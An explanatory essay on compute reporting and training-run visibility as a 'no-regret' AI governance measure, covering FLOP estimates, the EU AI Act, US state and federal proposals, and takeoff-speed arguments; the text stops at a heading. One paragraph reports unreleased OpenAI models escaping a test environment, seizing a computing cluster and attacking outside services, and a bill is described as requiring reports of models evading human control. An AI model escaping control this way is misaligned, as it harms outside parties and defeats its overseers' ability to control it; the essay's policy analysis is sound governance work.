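# Compute reporting and training-run visibility as a no-regret measure under fast and slow AI takeoff

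## What is the claim, and what do its terms mean?

Compute reporting is the practice or legal duty of telling a government or the public how much computing power an AI developer has or uses, and for what. Many people who work on AI governance think governments should know who is training large AI models, where, and with how much computing power. They call this a no-regret measure, a policy worth having in every scenario considered, because they expect the knowledge to help whether AI progress is gradual or explosive.

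### Making a model and counting the compute

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure, and training adjusts those numbers. In the first stage, pretraining, a developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model, which predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one). Software compares each prediction with the actual token and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is awkward to use, so the developer trains it further. This later training includes fine-tuning on smaller, chosen sets of examples and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, human raters or an automatic check score them, and software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

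After training, people use the model, and each answer takes additional computing power. Engineers call this stage inference. One answer uses very little compared with a training run, but for a system with hundreds of millions of users, the total can exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into making a model before anyone uses it. This total is different from a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. For example, an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*).

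For the usual kind of language model, a rule of thumb needs only two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from the mechanics of training. Making a prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, so 2 FLOP. Working out how to correct each parameter takes about twice as much, another 4. (Many recent models use only part of their parameters for any one token, and then only the active part goes into the formula.) Suppose a developer trains a model of 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

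6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 3.6 times the 10^25 FLOP at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and a little over a third of the 10^26 FLOP that a US executive order, since revoked, set as its reporting threshold in 2023. The same model would reach the US threshold if trained on about 42 trillion tokens, and would fall below the EU threshold if trained on 4 trillion. The run would take about 190,000 A100-weeks, or nine and a half weeks on a cluster of 20,000 A100s at their rated speed. Real clusters run slower than that, and at 40% of rated speed, a fairly ordinary figure, the run would take close to half a year.

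The arithmetic is simple, but there is no agreed standard for what to include. Published estimates usually cover the final pretraining run and leave out test runs and later training. The EU's law counts everything meant to improve the model before release, including compute used to generate artificial training data. Heim and Koessler prefer to count pretraining alone, partly because fine-tuning usually used about 1% as much compute. The highest figure they knew of was about 14%, excluding one small robotics model. They also think the exact method is not critical while the compute used in training runs grows about fourfold a year. That is reasonable on their numbers, because a 14% error equals about five weeks of growth at that rate. But those numbers date from 2024, before developers began using large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning, so the choice between the two ways of counting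 matters more now.

### Why computing power became the thing to watch

Developers buy compute on this scale because it has produced better models. When compute grows together with data and parameters, a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve, which researchers call a scaling law. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and the scores then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing marking, which gives no credit for a near miss. Either way, compute is a rough guide to which models will be the most capable, and a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. Heim and Koessler recommend it as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, but not as a measure of danger.

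*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case that governments could act on this. Its nineteen authors include staff of OpenAI and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The argument starts from the fact that chips are physical objects, so while one user occupies a chip, nobody else can. Data, algorithms and finished models are information, which anyone can copy at almost no cost once it is out. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

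From this the paper draws four properties. Large clusters are detectable: 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts before anyone has cooled them or wired them together, and they sit in buildings that can cover several football fields and need permits and power contracts. Access can be denied, since whoever holds the chips can cut a user off. Quantities can be measured, because chips can be counted and their speeds are known. And the chips come from very few suppliers. When the paper appeared, the Taiwanese firm TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four counts and rate neither data, nor algorithms, nor skilled people high on any. (Skill is especially hard to put a number on, and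 civil liberties rightly limit how far a state may track the people who have it.)

A reporting duty relies mostly on detection and measurement. A regulator can check a company's reported figures against its buildings, electricity supply and chip purchases, but nobody can check a statement about algorithms this way. The power to deny access to compute is used only after someone has broken a rule, and the small number of suppliers mainly makes it easier for the regulator to know whom to ask.

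An observer who can see a data centre may still know little about what happens inside it. Sastry and colleagues note that most large data centres hold general-purpose hardware rather than AI supercomputers, and that a determined owner could hide one underground at extra cost. Most AI development also runs on rented chips, so the owner of a data centre is often not the developer using it. This is why there is interest in reports from both developers and the cloud companies that rent out the chips.

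Training-run visibility, the broader term, covers whatever outsiders know about who is training large models, where, when and at what scale, whether from a report or a satellite picture. Sastry and colleagues discuss required reporting, estimates from public information, an international register of AI chips, and ways to monitor what chips are doing without exposing the details. They say they disagree widely about which of the paper's policies would be desirable.

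### Slow and fast takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. People have argued about its speed since at least 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with inventions building on one another over decades or centuries. Yudkowsky thought takeoff could be far more abrupt.

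The philosopher Nick Bostrom put clock times on the idea in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days, in the summary given by *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on the book. Bostrom's model of the process is a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

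Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Takeoff is explosive when AI systems begin to supply that effort and increase it faster than the remaining problems get harder.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defined takeoff speed by economic growth. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Doubling in four years still means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% for the world economy in recent decades. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because he thought a somewhat worse version of a powerful AI would be easier to build, so someone would build it first, and it would already change the world a great deal.

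Economic output can be a misleading measure of takeoff speed, though. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes how growth could jump even if AI improves steadily, because AI might make up only a small part of the economy until late on. In a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson instead measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. He estimated that this would take about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within a year after that. Astral Codex Ten compares this to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but not gentle. AI Impacts, a research group, notes that the criteria for saying a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous.

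For policy purposes, calendar time is the most useful measure of takeoff speed because it determines how long officials have to act. Here, a slow takeoff is one that takes many years, and a fast takeoff is one that takes months or less. Some serious forecasts fall between the two. In Davidson's forecast, the last stage, from full automation to clearly superhuman systems, could take most of a year. A policy meant to suit every takeoff speed has to work at these intermediate speeds too.

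Takeoff speed is also separate from the number of companies involved, although the early debate conflated them. Christiano's abstract calls a breakthrough within a small group fast and an acceleration across the wider economy slow. But one company could stay ahead throughout a slow takeoff. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* examines that case (DSA means decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to overpower all rivals), and the answer depends largely on how far ideas leak. Suppose the leading project discovers 10% of its new ideas in-house and takes the other 90% from public work that its rivals can also read. Its lead, measured in months, then shrinks as general progress speeds up. According to the review, keeping a three-year lead becomes almost as hard as extending it to thirty years. A lead is easier to maintain when laboratories keep their methods secret. A fast takeoff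 could also involve several companies if they are close together when it begins.

### Where "no-regret" comes from

The phrase "no regrets" comes from the climate politics of the late 1980s. The Los Angeles Times' *40-Nation Environmental Panel* reported a speech to an international panel in January 1989 by James Baker, the new US Secretary of State. Baker said that while scientists worked to understand climate change better, the first steps against it should be justified on their own merits. This position became known as "no regrets". It gave the US government a reason to act before the science was settled, but also a limit on how far to go. *Framework Agreement on Climate Change* describes how, in the climate treaty talks, the United States supported programmes that were useful in their own right and refused binding targets and timetables.

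Specialists have since used the term in a stricter and a looser sense. In the strict sense, a no-regrets policy brings net benefits to society "whether or not there is climate change", according to the glossary of the *Working Group III* report on cutting emissions from the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel. Benefits such as lower energy bills and cleaner local air must cover the policy's whole cost, without counting the avoided warming. People who plan for adapting to a changed climate often use the looser sense. IUCN (2022), the conservation body, quotes a World Bank definition under which a measure qualifies if it would be justified in every plausible future.

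The AI usage is closer to the World Bank's than to the IPCC's, and the difference matters for compute reporting. Under the World Bank's looser test, the benefits of reporting must outweigh its burdens in both a slow and a fast takeoff. Under the IPCC's test, they would also have to do so if no takeoff came. They might, since Sastry and colleagues mention other benefits, such as better figures on the environmental impact of training. But that is a separate argument, and someone who doubts that takeoff will happen at all is entitled to ask for it.

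In March 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, applied the phrase "no regret" to AI policy in *Import AI 405*, an issue of a weekly newsletter. He listed four such actions: building up outside organisations that measure and evaluate AI systems, having governments monitor the economy for AI-driven change, investing in chip manufacturing and electricity, and improving security at the leading laboratories. Clark was writing about timelines, meaning how soon powerful AI arrives, not how fast things move afterwards. He argued that all four actions would be useful whether it arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040, but would almost certainly not be enough if it arrived by 2027.

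Compute reporting is neither on the list nor among the steps that Clark thought people might regret if powerful AI turned out to be further off, which included compulsory outside testing before release and security strict enough to make laboratories miserable places to work. Like outside measurement and economic monitoring, which are on the list, it produces information and stops nobody from doing anything. But most proposals would make it a legal duty, like compulsory testing, and Clark worried that mandates add friction and can provoke backlash.

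## What do governments learn about training runs today?

As of December 2026, the EU's AI Act is the only law in force in Europe or the United States that requires a developer to tell a government about a large training run because of its size. The US government drafted a broader requirement in 2024 but dropped it. Three American states have since passed laws that require developers of the largest models to report on their safety practices and on accidents, but these laws let them start a new training run without notifying anyone.

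The rules differ in which details they require (who is training, where, with how much compute and for what purpose) and in how early governments receive the report.

### The American reporting rule, 2023 to 2025

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, called for two kinds of report. Companies developing or planning to develop large general-purpose models with dangerous potential had to tell the government about their training activities, their safety tests, and who held the finished model's parameters. Anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power, even if they trained nothing on it themselves. The second requirement therefore also covered cloud companies that rent their chips to developers.

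The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a compulsory survey to known developers on 26 January 2024. It then drafted a permanent rule, which appeared in the Federal Register (2024) that September. BIS relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information about industries the military depends on.

BIS's draft rule applied to any US company or person that carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, or planned one within six months. It also applied to anyone acquiring a cluster with a theoretical speed above 10^20 operations per second and fast enough connections between its machines. Such a cluster would need about 320,000 A100 chips and could perform 10^26 operations in eleven and a half days at full speed, or in about a month at a more realistic 40%. BIS estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded these thresholds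 at the time, and that the paperwork would take a total of 5,000 hours a year.

By 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, a company would email BIS to report what it had done in the past quarter and what it planned for the next six months. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop, so BIS would also have known when a large developer paused.

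How much warning this gave BIS depended on how far ahead the developer planned. A company that knew in early January about a run starting in May would have told BIS three and a half months ahead. But a company that decided on a run in late April and started it at once could have waited until 15 July to report it. Its detailed answers might then have arrived in mid-August, after a three-month run had finished.

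BIS's questions would have covered training activities, security measures, ownership of the parameters, test results and other matters of safety or national security. The executive order required reports on the location of clusters. The draft's list of topics left this out, but BIS could still have asked about it. The answers would have been confidential.

President Trump revoked several of Biden's directives in January 2025, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists Biden's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* as defunct. Its entry on the draft rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), shows that the rule was never finalized. The government therefore had the results of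 one survey, and the quarterly reports never began.

### Notification in the European Union

*Article 52* of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP or it becomes known that it will. The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets this condition. In practice, this means the estimated compute and how it was calculated, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

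The words "becomes known" mean that notice can be due before training starts. The Commission's guidelines expect providers to know by then whether a model will pass the threshold, because large runs take a lot of planning and developers reserve the computing power in advance (quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*). The model from the previous section, for example, needs 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and close to half a year of training. If its developer settles the plan a month before starting, the notice is due about two weeks before the run begins and more than six months before there is a finished model to test.

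The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. But the European Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to its *General FAQ*. A developer that waits until its model passes 10^25 FLOP therefore takes a legal risk.

The duty has applied since 2 August 2025. The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, kept the two-week deadline (summary in the European Commission's *Article 52*). Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, when the Commission's AI Office gained the power to demand documents, get access to models, order corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)).

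When a provider notifies the Commission of a model, it can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk if it learns of the model without being notified. It must publish and update a list of these models while protecting trade secrets, so the public should learn some of what the Commission knows.

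The list should be short enough for a small office to read every notice properly. As of June 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had counted 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25 FLOP, from 12 developers (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*).

The notices contain little information, though. Article 52 does not require the provider to name the data centre, the owner of the chips or the purpose of the model. The AI Office can now ask for more, but it has to know what to ask. The duty to notify also depends on a provider placing a model on the EU market, so it does not cover models that companies use only internally.

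### What the American states collect

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its most demanding requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, which explains how they test for dangerous abilities and act on the results. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if danger is imminent (Rijo).

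An incident report states the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, also sets up a confidential channel for large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

None of this is a declaration of a training run. A safety framework describes a company's general policy, so a company could start a run ten times larger than its last one without changing its framework. An incident report arrives only after something has gone wrong. California officials can infer that a company covered by the law works above 10^26 operations, but they cannot tell how far above, at which site, or whether another run has begun.

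SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy, according to *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), with Scott Singer as lead writer. They describe an approach that trusts companies to design their own risk management and gives government bodies ways to check the companies' claims. They also think California still has to respond to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. An official worried about that would want to know about training runs as well as safety policies.

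New York and Illinois have followed California. On 27 March 2026, Governor Hochul signed New York's amended RAISE Act, which uses the same compute threshold and revenue test as California's law. Developers must publish safety plans, report catastrophic incidents, and accept oversight by the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Intelligibberish's *AI Regulation Tracker* (2026).

Illinois's SB 315 adds an independent auditor, who checks whether a developer is following its own policies (Fortune 2026, reporting before the bill was enacted). The bill is now law, and the audits begin in 2028 (Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026)). An auditor may well come across records of training runs, but because the audit tests compliance with the developer's policies, it will cover compute mainly where those policies mention it.

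CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on writing and publishing safety frameworks, both in these laws and in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The consensus does not cover compute reporting.

### Bills and voluntary commitments in Washington

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July 2026. It would bar large developers from developing or operating a model above 10^26 operations unless they register each year with a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. A developer counts as large if it has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.

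The registration covers the company's identity, office addresses, main owners and contact people, but not its data centres, compute or planned runs. A company counts as a frontier developer once it has started training a model of this size, and it must register within 90 days of qualifying as a large frontier developer, though no company has to register in the first year. A new name on the register would therefore show that the company had started at least one such run, but the register would not show any later runs.

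The bill would also require large developers to send the Under Secretary a confidential summary of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The very largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside verifier, who would have access to their records and report at least twice a year.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk (Rep. Trahan's office, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). The Secretary could halt a training run this way, but no developer would have to announce a run. The bill would displace the three state laws on the subjects it covers. The Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, which matters if training comes to require less compute.

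The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), from Representative Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to report certain events and discoveries within seven days. The Commerce Department would decide which models to cover, based on their abilities or another threshold. Developers would have to report attempts by a model to evade human control, theft of a model's parameters, and evidence that a model can greatly speed up or automate AI research without being prompted to, among other things. That last item is more direct evidence of a fast takeoff than the size of a training run, but reporting it depends on the developer noticing the ability and judging it serious, while reporting compute requires no such judgement. In return, the bill would bar governments from using the reports to regulate the developer, except to deal with the danger itself or enforce the reporting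 duty.

Neither bill is law. The FRONTIER Act is pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)), and the incident bill went to the same committee in June (LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026)). A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would instead use a compute threshold to trigger compulsory testing by the Department of Energy before release (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*).

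For now, the federal government relies on promises from AI companies. In September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December they agreed on deadlines (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards in place, and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

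AI labs will hire auditors, but no date applies to the auditors' work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). None of the commitments that do have dates is a report on compute or training runs. A separate voluntary scheme lets companies submit models for government testing up to 30 days before release (Goryachev, 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*), when training is essentially over.

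| Regime | Status, December 2026 | Report goes to | When | What it covers about a training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 and draft Commerce rule | Ended January 2025; rule never final | US Commerce Department | Quarterly, looking six months ahead | Who, how much, planned activity; cluster locations under the order |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | European Commission | Within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP or knowing it will happen | Who and how much |
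| California SB 53 | In force | The public; Office of Emergency Services | Incidents: 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | No declaration of runs |
| New York RAISE Act | Amended version signed March 2026 | The public; the state | After incidents | No declaration of runs |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits from 2028 | Similar to California, plus an auditor | After incidents; audits | No declaration of runs |
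| FRONTIER Act | Bill in House committee | US Commerce Department | Yearly registration; risk summaries every three months | Who, and that at least one run has begun |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill in House committee | US Commerce Department | Within seven days of an event or discovery | No declaration of runs |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Internal team, auditor and board committee | First dates: 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | No declaration of runs among the dated commitments |

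### What is visible without any report

Governments can also learn about training from the outside. Anyone can buy satellite pictures of a large data centre, and building permits and power contracts leave records. Publicly traded companies publish what they spend on buildings and equipment, though usually as one total for the whole firm. Epoch AI combines satellite images, permits and company statements to track the largest AI data centres and estimate their capacity. Cooling equipment helps indicate capacity because chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat.

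A rough calculation shows how far this gets an observer. Suppose a site supplies 250 megawatts to its servers. On the figures that Sastry and colleagues gave for Nvidia's H100 chips, that is enough for about 200,000 of them. Each performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at its rated speed, so at 40% of that speed:

200,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^19 FLOP per second

This site could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because newer chips do more work per watt and an observer may not know which chips the site uses. A government could still conclude from it that the site can train models above every threshold in the table.

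A satellite picture of a data center does not reveal whether anyone is training a large model there. The chips could be answering users' questions or running hundreds of small experiments, and the building would look the same from above. A training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the EU threshold, would keep the site busy for only about a week. Detailed electricity data might help, because thousands of chips training one model tend to speed up and slow down together, but monthly satellite pictures will not. If the owner rents out the chips, a picture also does not identify the developer.

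Epoch AI's count of 33 models covers only those publicly disclosed, and in many cases the compute is an outside estimate because the developer has not published it. BIS cited Epoch AI's work in its draft rule to support the statement that the rule's threshold was above virtually all models in use. BIS had sent out its own compulsory survey eight months earlier, but perhaps cited Epoch AI because the survey answers were confidential. Public estimates were good enough for a regulator to set a threshold, but BIS could not have learned from them which company was planning a run for the following spring.

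A report can supply that plan, along with the developer's name and the run's purpose. Outside observation makes the report harder to falsify. If a developer declares one modest run at a site that could have completed six runs of 10^26 FLOP in the same three months, a regulator can ask what the chips were used for the rest of the time. The developer may have an ordinary answer, such as serving customers, but it would have to fit the electricity records.

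This check only works if the regulator knows which building the run took place in. The EU does not require notices to include this, so the AI Office would need to request the location separately. The 2023 US executive order would have required companies to report both planned runs and cluster locations to the same department.

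## Why might the same information help in both a slow and a fast takeoff?

Nobody can yet tell which kind of takeoff is coming, if either is. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, reviewed the evidence on whether AI is already speeding up its own development. Anthropic's tests suggested that its recent models had moved onto a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speedup. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have talked about fully automating AI research by 2028. The Institute thinks such automation could make progress far faster, but might only maintain the current pace.

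A government may run out of time to prepare if it waits to learn how fast AI takeoff will be, and may prepare for the wrong thing if it guesses. Supporters of compute reporting think a government in this position would want the information whether takeoff turns out to be fast or slow.

### The argument, premise by premise

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) sets out the general argument most fully. Winter and Bullock, who work at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and spend freely on the ability to regulate well later. Their argument rests on four assumptions.

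They assume, without trying to prove it, that there is a real possibility of transformative AI arriving within ten years, meaning AI that sets off a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. They also accept that most of the policies they recommend will be redundant if progress levels off, so their recommendations offer little to someone who expects no takeoff.

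They also assume deep uncertainty about what such systems will be able to do, what good and harm will follow, and how best to respond. They see this as a reason not to write detailed rules now. In 1992, for example, the US Congress regulated home taping in the Audio Home Recording Act, but the personal computer made most of the law obsolete almost at once. Gathering facts carries less of this risk, because an agency can change its questions more easily than Congress can rewrite a statute.

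Winter and Bullock argue that a technology with major military uses will eventually need some government oversight. They compare AI with nuclear weapons, which hardly anyone would let private citizens buy freely. If oversight is coming anyway, AI companies have as much reason as the public to want competent officials.

Finally, they assume that building the capacity to govern such systems takes years, because an agency has to recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways to handle trade secrets and obtain legal powers. Takeoff speed matters more for this assumption than for the others. If an agency needs two years to prepare and starts when a six-month takeoff begins, the takeoff will be over before the agency is ready. In a ten-year takeoff, it could start late and still be ready for most of it, so the case for starting now would depend on how little it costs and how much officials learn along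 the way.

Winter and Bullock conclude that governments should begin collecting information early. They say companies should publish some of it and report the more sensitive part to an agency in confidence. Plans for a future training run would belong in the confidential part.

Winter and Bullock think such reports would be a very small burden on companies. They say the BIS draft rule meant that about five companies would each send an email every few months, but that leaves out the follow-up questions. BIS's estimate of the yearly paperwork, split among five companies, comes to 1,000 hours each. That is about half of one employee's working year, which is still trivial for a company that spends billions on AI. Winter and Bullock add that none of the affected AI companies objected to the basic idea when BIS asked for comments. OpenAI and Anthropic did ask for changes to what the reports contain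 and how often they are due, and stressed that BIS would have to keep the reports secure.

Winter and Bullock consider two writers who disagree, to show that their conclusion holds in very different futures. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expects the US government to take over the development of the most advanced AI, perhaps from 2027 or 2028. Vitalik Buterin, a cryptocurrency pioneer, wants to avoid a future in which development is closed and centralised. Winter and Bullock argue that a well-informed government would run Aschenbrenner's project better and would also be less likely to seize control in a panic, the outcome Buterin fears. The claim about panic is plausible but not certain, since an alarming report could also cause one.

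The four assumptions support gathering information in general, but they support compute reporting only if compute figures are among the facts worth having. Winter and Bullock do not argue this at length. When they describe what BIS wanted to collect, they mention safety tests and the protection of model parameters. They also warn that a compute threshold fixed in a statute soon goes out of date, and they would let an agency define which models count. Sastry and colleagues supply the missing step by arguing that outsiders can measure compute. Officials may learn more about danger from a company's safety tests, but its compute figures are easier to check.

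### Who else agrees, and on what

Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay from November 2025, is the best evidence that the argument appeals to people with opposite forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who worked on the AI 2027 forecast, expect progress to accelerate dramatically once AI systems automate AI research. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Yet all five want developers to report on safety and governments to build the expertise to track the industry. They also agree that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous and that governments should watch for it.

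Their list of what companies should share covers trends in AI abilities, the constraints that companies try to build into their models, control techniques, incidents and test results, but does not mention compute. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* states, in similarly general terms, that effective governance requires visibility, in a passage on AI that speeds up its own development.

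The Institute for Progress gets closer to compute. It was responding to a letter of July 2026 in which over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to "pace" automated AI research. The Institute was unsure whether anyone should slow this research down, so it looked for preparations that would be worthwhile in any case. It proposed that each one should:

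- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely;
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

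*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, summarises the measures that passed, several of which concern compute. The Institute wants companies to publish how they divide their computing power among the stages of training, other research and serving customers. It also wants intelligence agencies to find out where foreign competitors keep large numbers of chips, and BIS to build a registry of AI chips from chipmakers' sales records.

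But it does not recommend a law forcing companies to publish their compute figures. It would reserve legal mandates for risk management, incident reports, whistleblower protection, and the documents that describe how a company wants its models to behave. None of the 23 measures would require companies to declare a training run. This is not quite a rejection of such a requirement, because the Institute was discussing publication, and it allows that some sensitive information may be suitable to share only with the government.

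The voluntary approach also fits poorly with the Institute's own criterion about cautious companies, because a company that publishes its figures reveals them to rivals that may keep theirs secret. The Institute replies that the leading companies already understand most of the general technical facts, and that the public interest in company-specific figures outweighs their commercial sensitivity. Those arguments may justify publication, but they don't give any single company a reason to publish first. A legal duty would bind all American developers equally, though not their Chinese competitors.

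*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) tests policies against three political arrangements instead of different takeoff speeds. In the first, the countries that already have advanced AI keep it from spreading and agree on norms for its use. In the second, inspectors verify that countries keep to limits on development. In the third, an international body holds a monopoly on the most advanced systems. The paper concludes that it is too early to say which arrangement is most feasible, but that some steps would help under all three.

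These steps include compute monitoring, mainly through hardware built into chips to track them and records of who buys them. Such tracking makes it harder for a country to break out of an agreement in secret and lets inspectors be less intrusive later. The paper also mentions monitoring what advanced chips do, but this matters less under a monopoly, because if only one body has enough chips to build the most advanced systems, nobody needs to supervise each country's training runs closely.

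Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, likewise favours a chip registry. This guest post for the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, considers four futures, ranging from an international agreement that slows takeoff to a race between private companies with hardly any oversight. Marsh thinks preparing for an agreement has few drawbacks in any of them. So support for tracking chips is broad, but few of these writers call for mandatory reporting of training runs.

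### What officials would do with it

In a slow takeoff, officials would mostly use the reports to track trends. If ten companies reported every quarter for ten years, the agency would receive 400 reports, enough to show how many developers cross a threshold each year and how fast their runs grow. If the number of companies above 10^26 FLOP rises from five to forty, the agency can raise the threshold so that staff still have time to read every report properly. If worrying abilities appear in smaller models, it can lower the threshold or add a different test.

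Officials could also use this information to trace incidents. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. According to the Institute for Progress, neither California's nor New York's law would have required OpenAI to disclose this. An agency with a list of large clusters and their operators would have had only a few companies to contact once a victim reported the attack. This would have saved time, though the list would not prove who was responsible.

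Handling the reports would also train the staff. Winter and Bullock expect an agency that starts only in an emergency to make worse decisions and protect company secrets less well. In a six-month takeoff, the same ten companies would file only 20 quarterly reports, so officials would already need to know how to read them.

In a fast takeoff, the most recent entries matter more than the trend. If a company told the government that its newest model could do most of the company's research unaided, officials would want to know at once which other companies have enough compute to be close behind, whom to call there, and which data centres could train or run such a model. Without a list, they would have to gather names and addresses during the weeks when they most needed to make decisions.

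If governments or companies then agreed to a pause, they would need to know whether everyone was keeping it. Marsh writes that a deal could collapse if one side suspected the other of hiding chips or of using its declared chips for forbidden training. A registry addresses the first suspicion, but the second calls for inspectors or technical checks at each site, such as using power meters to infer what kind of work a data centre's chips are doing. The Institute for Progress reports that the technology for such checks is immature and that perhaps 50 people in the world are working on verification.

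During a pause, inspectors could use the quarterly reports to decide which sites to visit and to see how much computing power each site had before the pause began. The reports alone would not be enough to enforce the pause, because a company could start and finish a training run between two of them. The 250-megawatt site in the earlier example could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks.

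The two takeoffs therefore call for somewhat different information. A government adjusting thresholds in a slow takeoff only needs to know who trained a model and with how much compute. A government trying to find the right building in a fast takeoff also needs locations, so the EU's notices suit a slow takeoff better.

### Three strengths of "no-regret"

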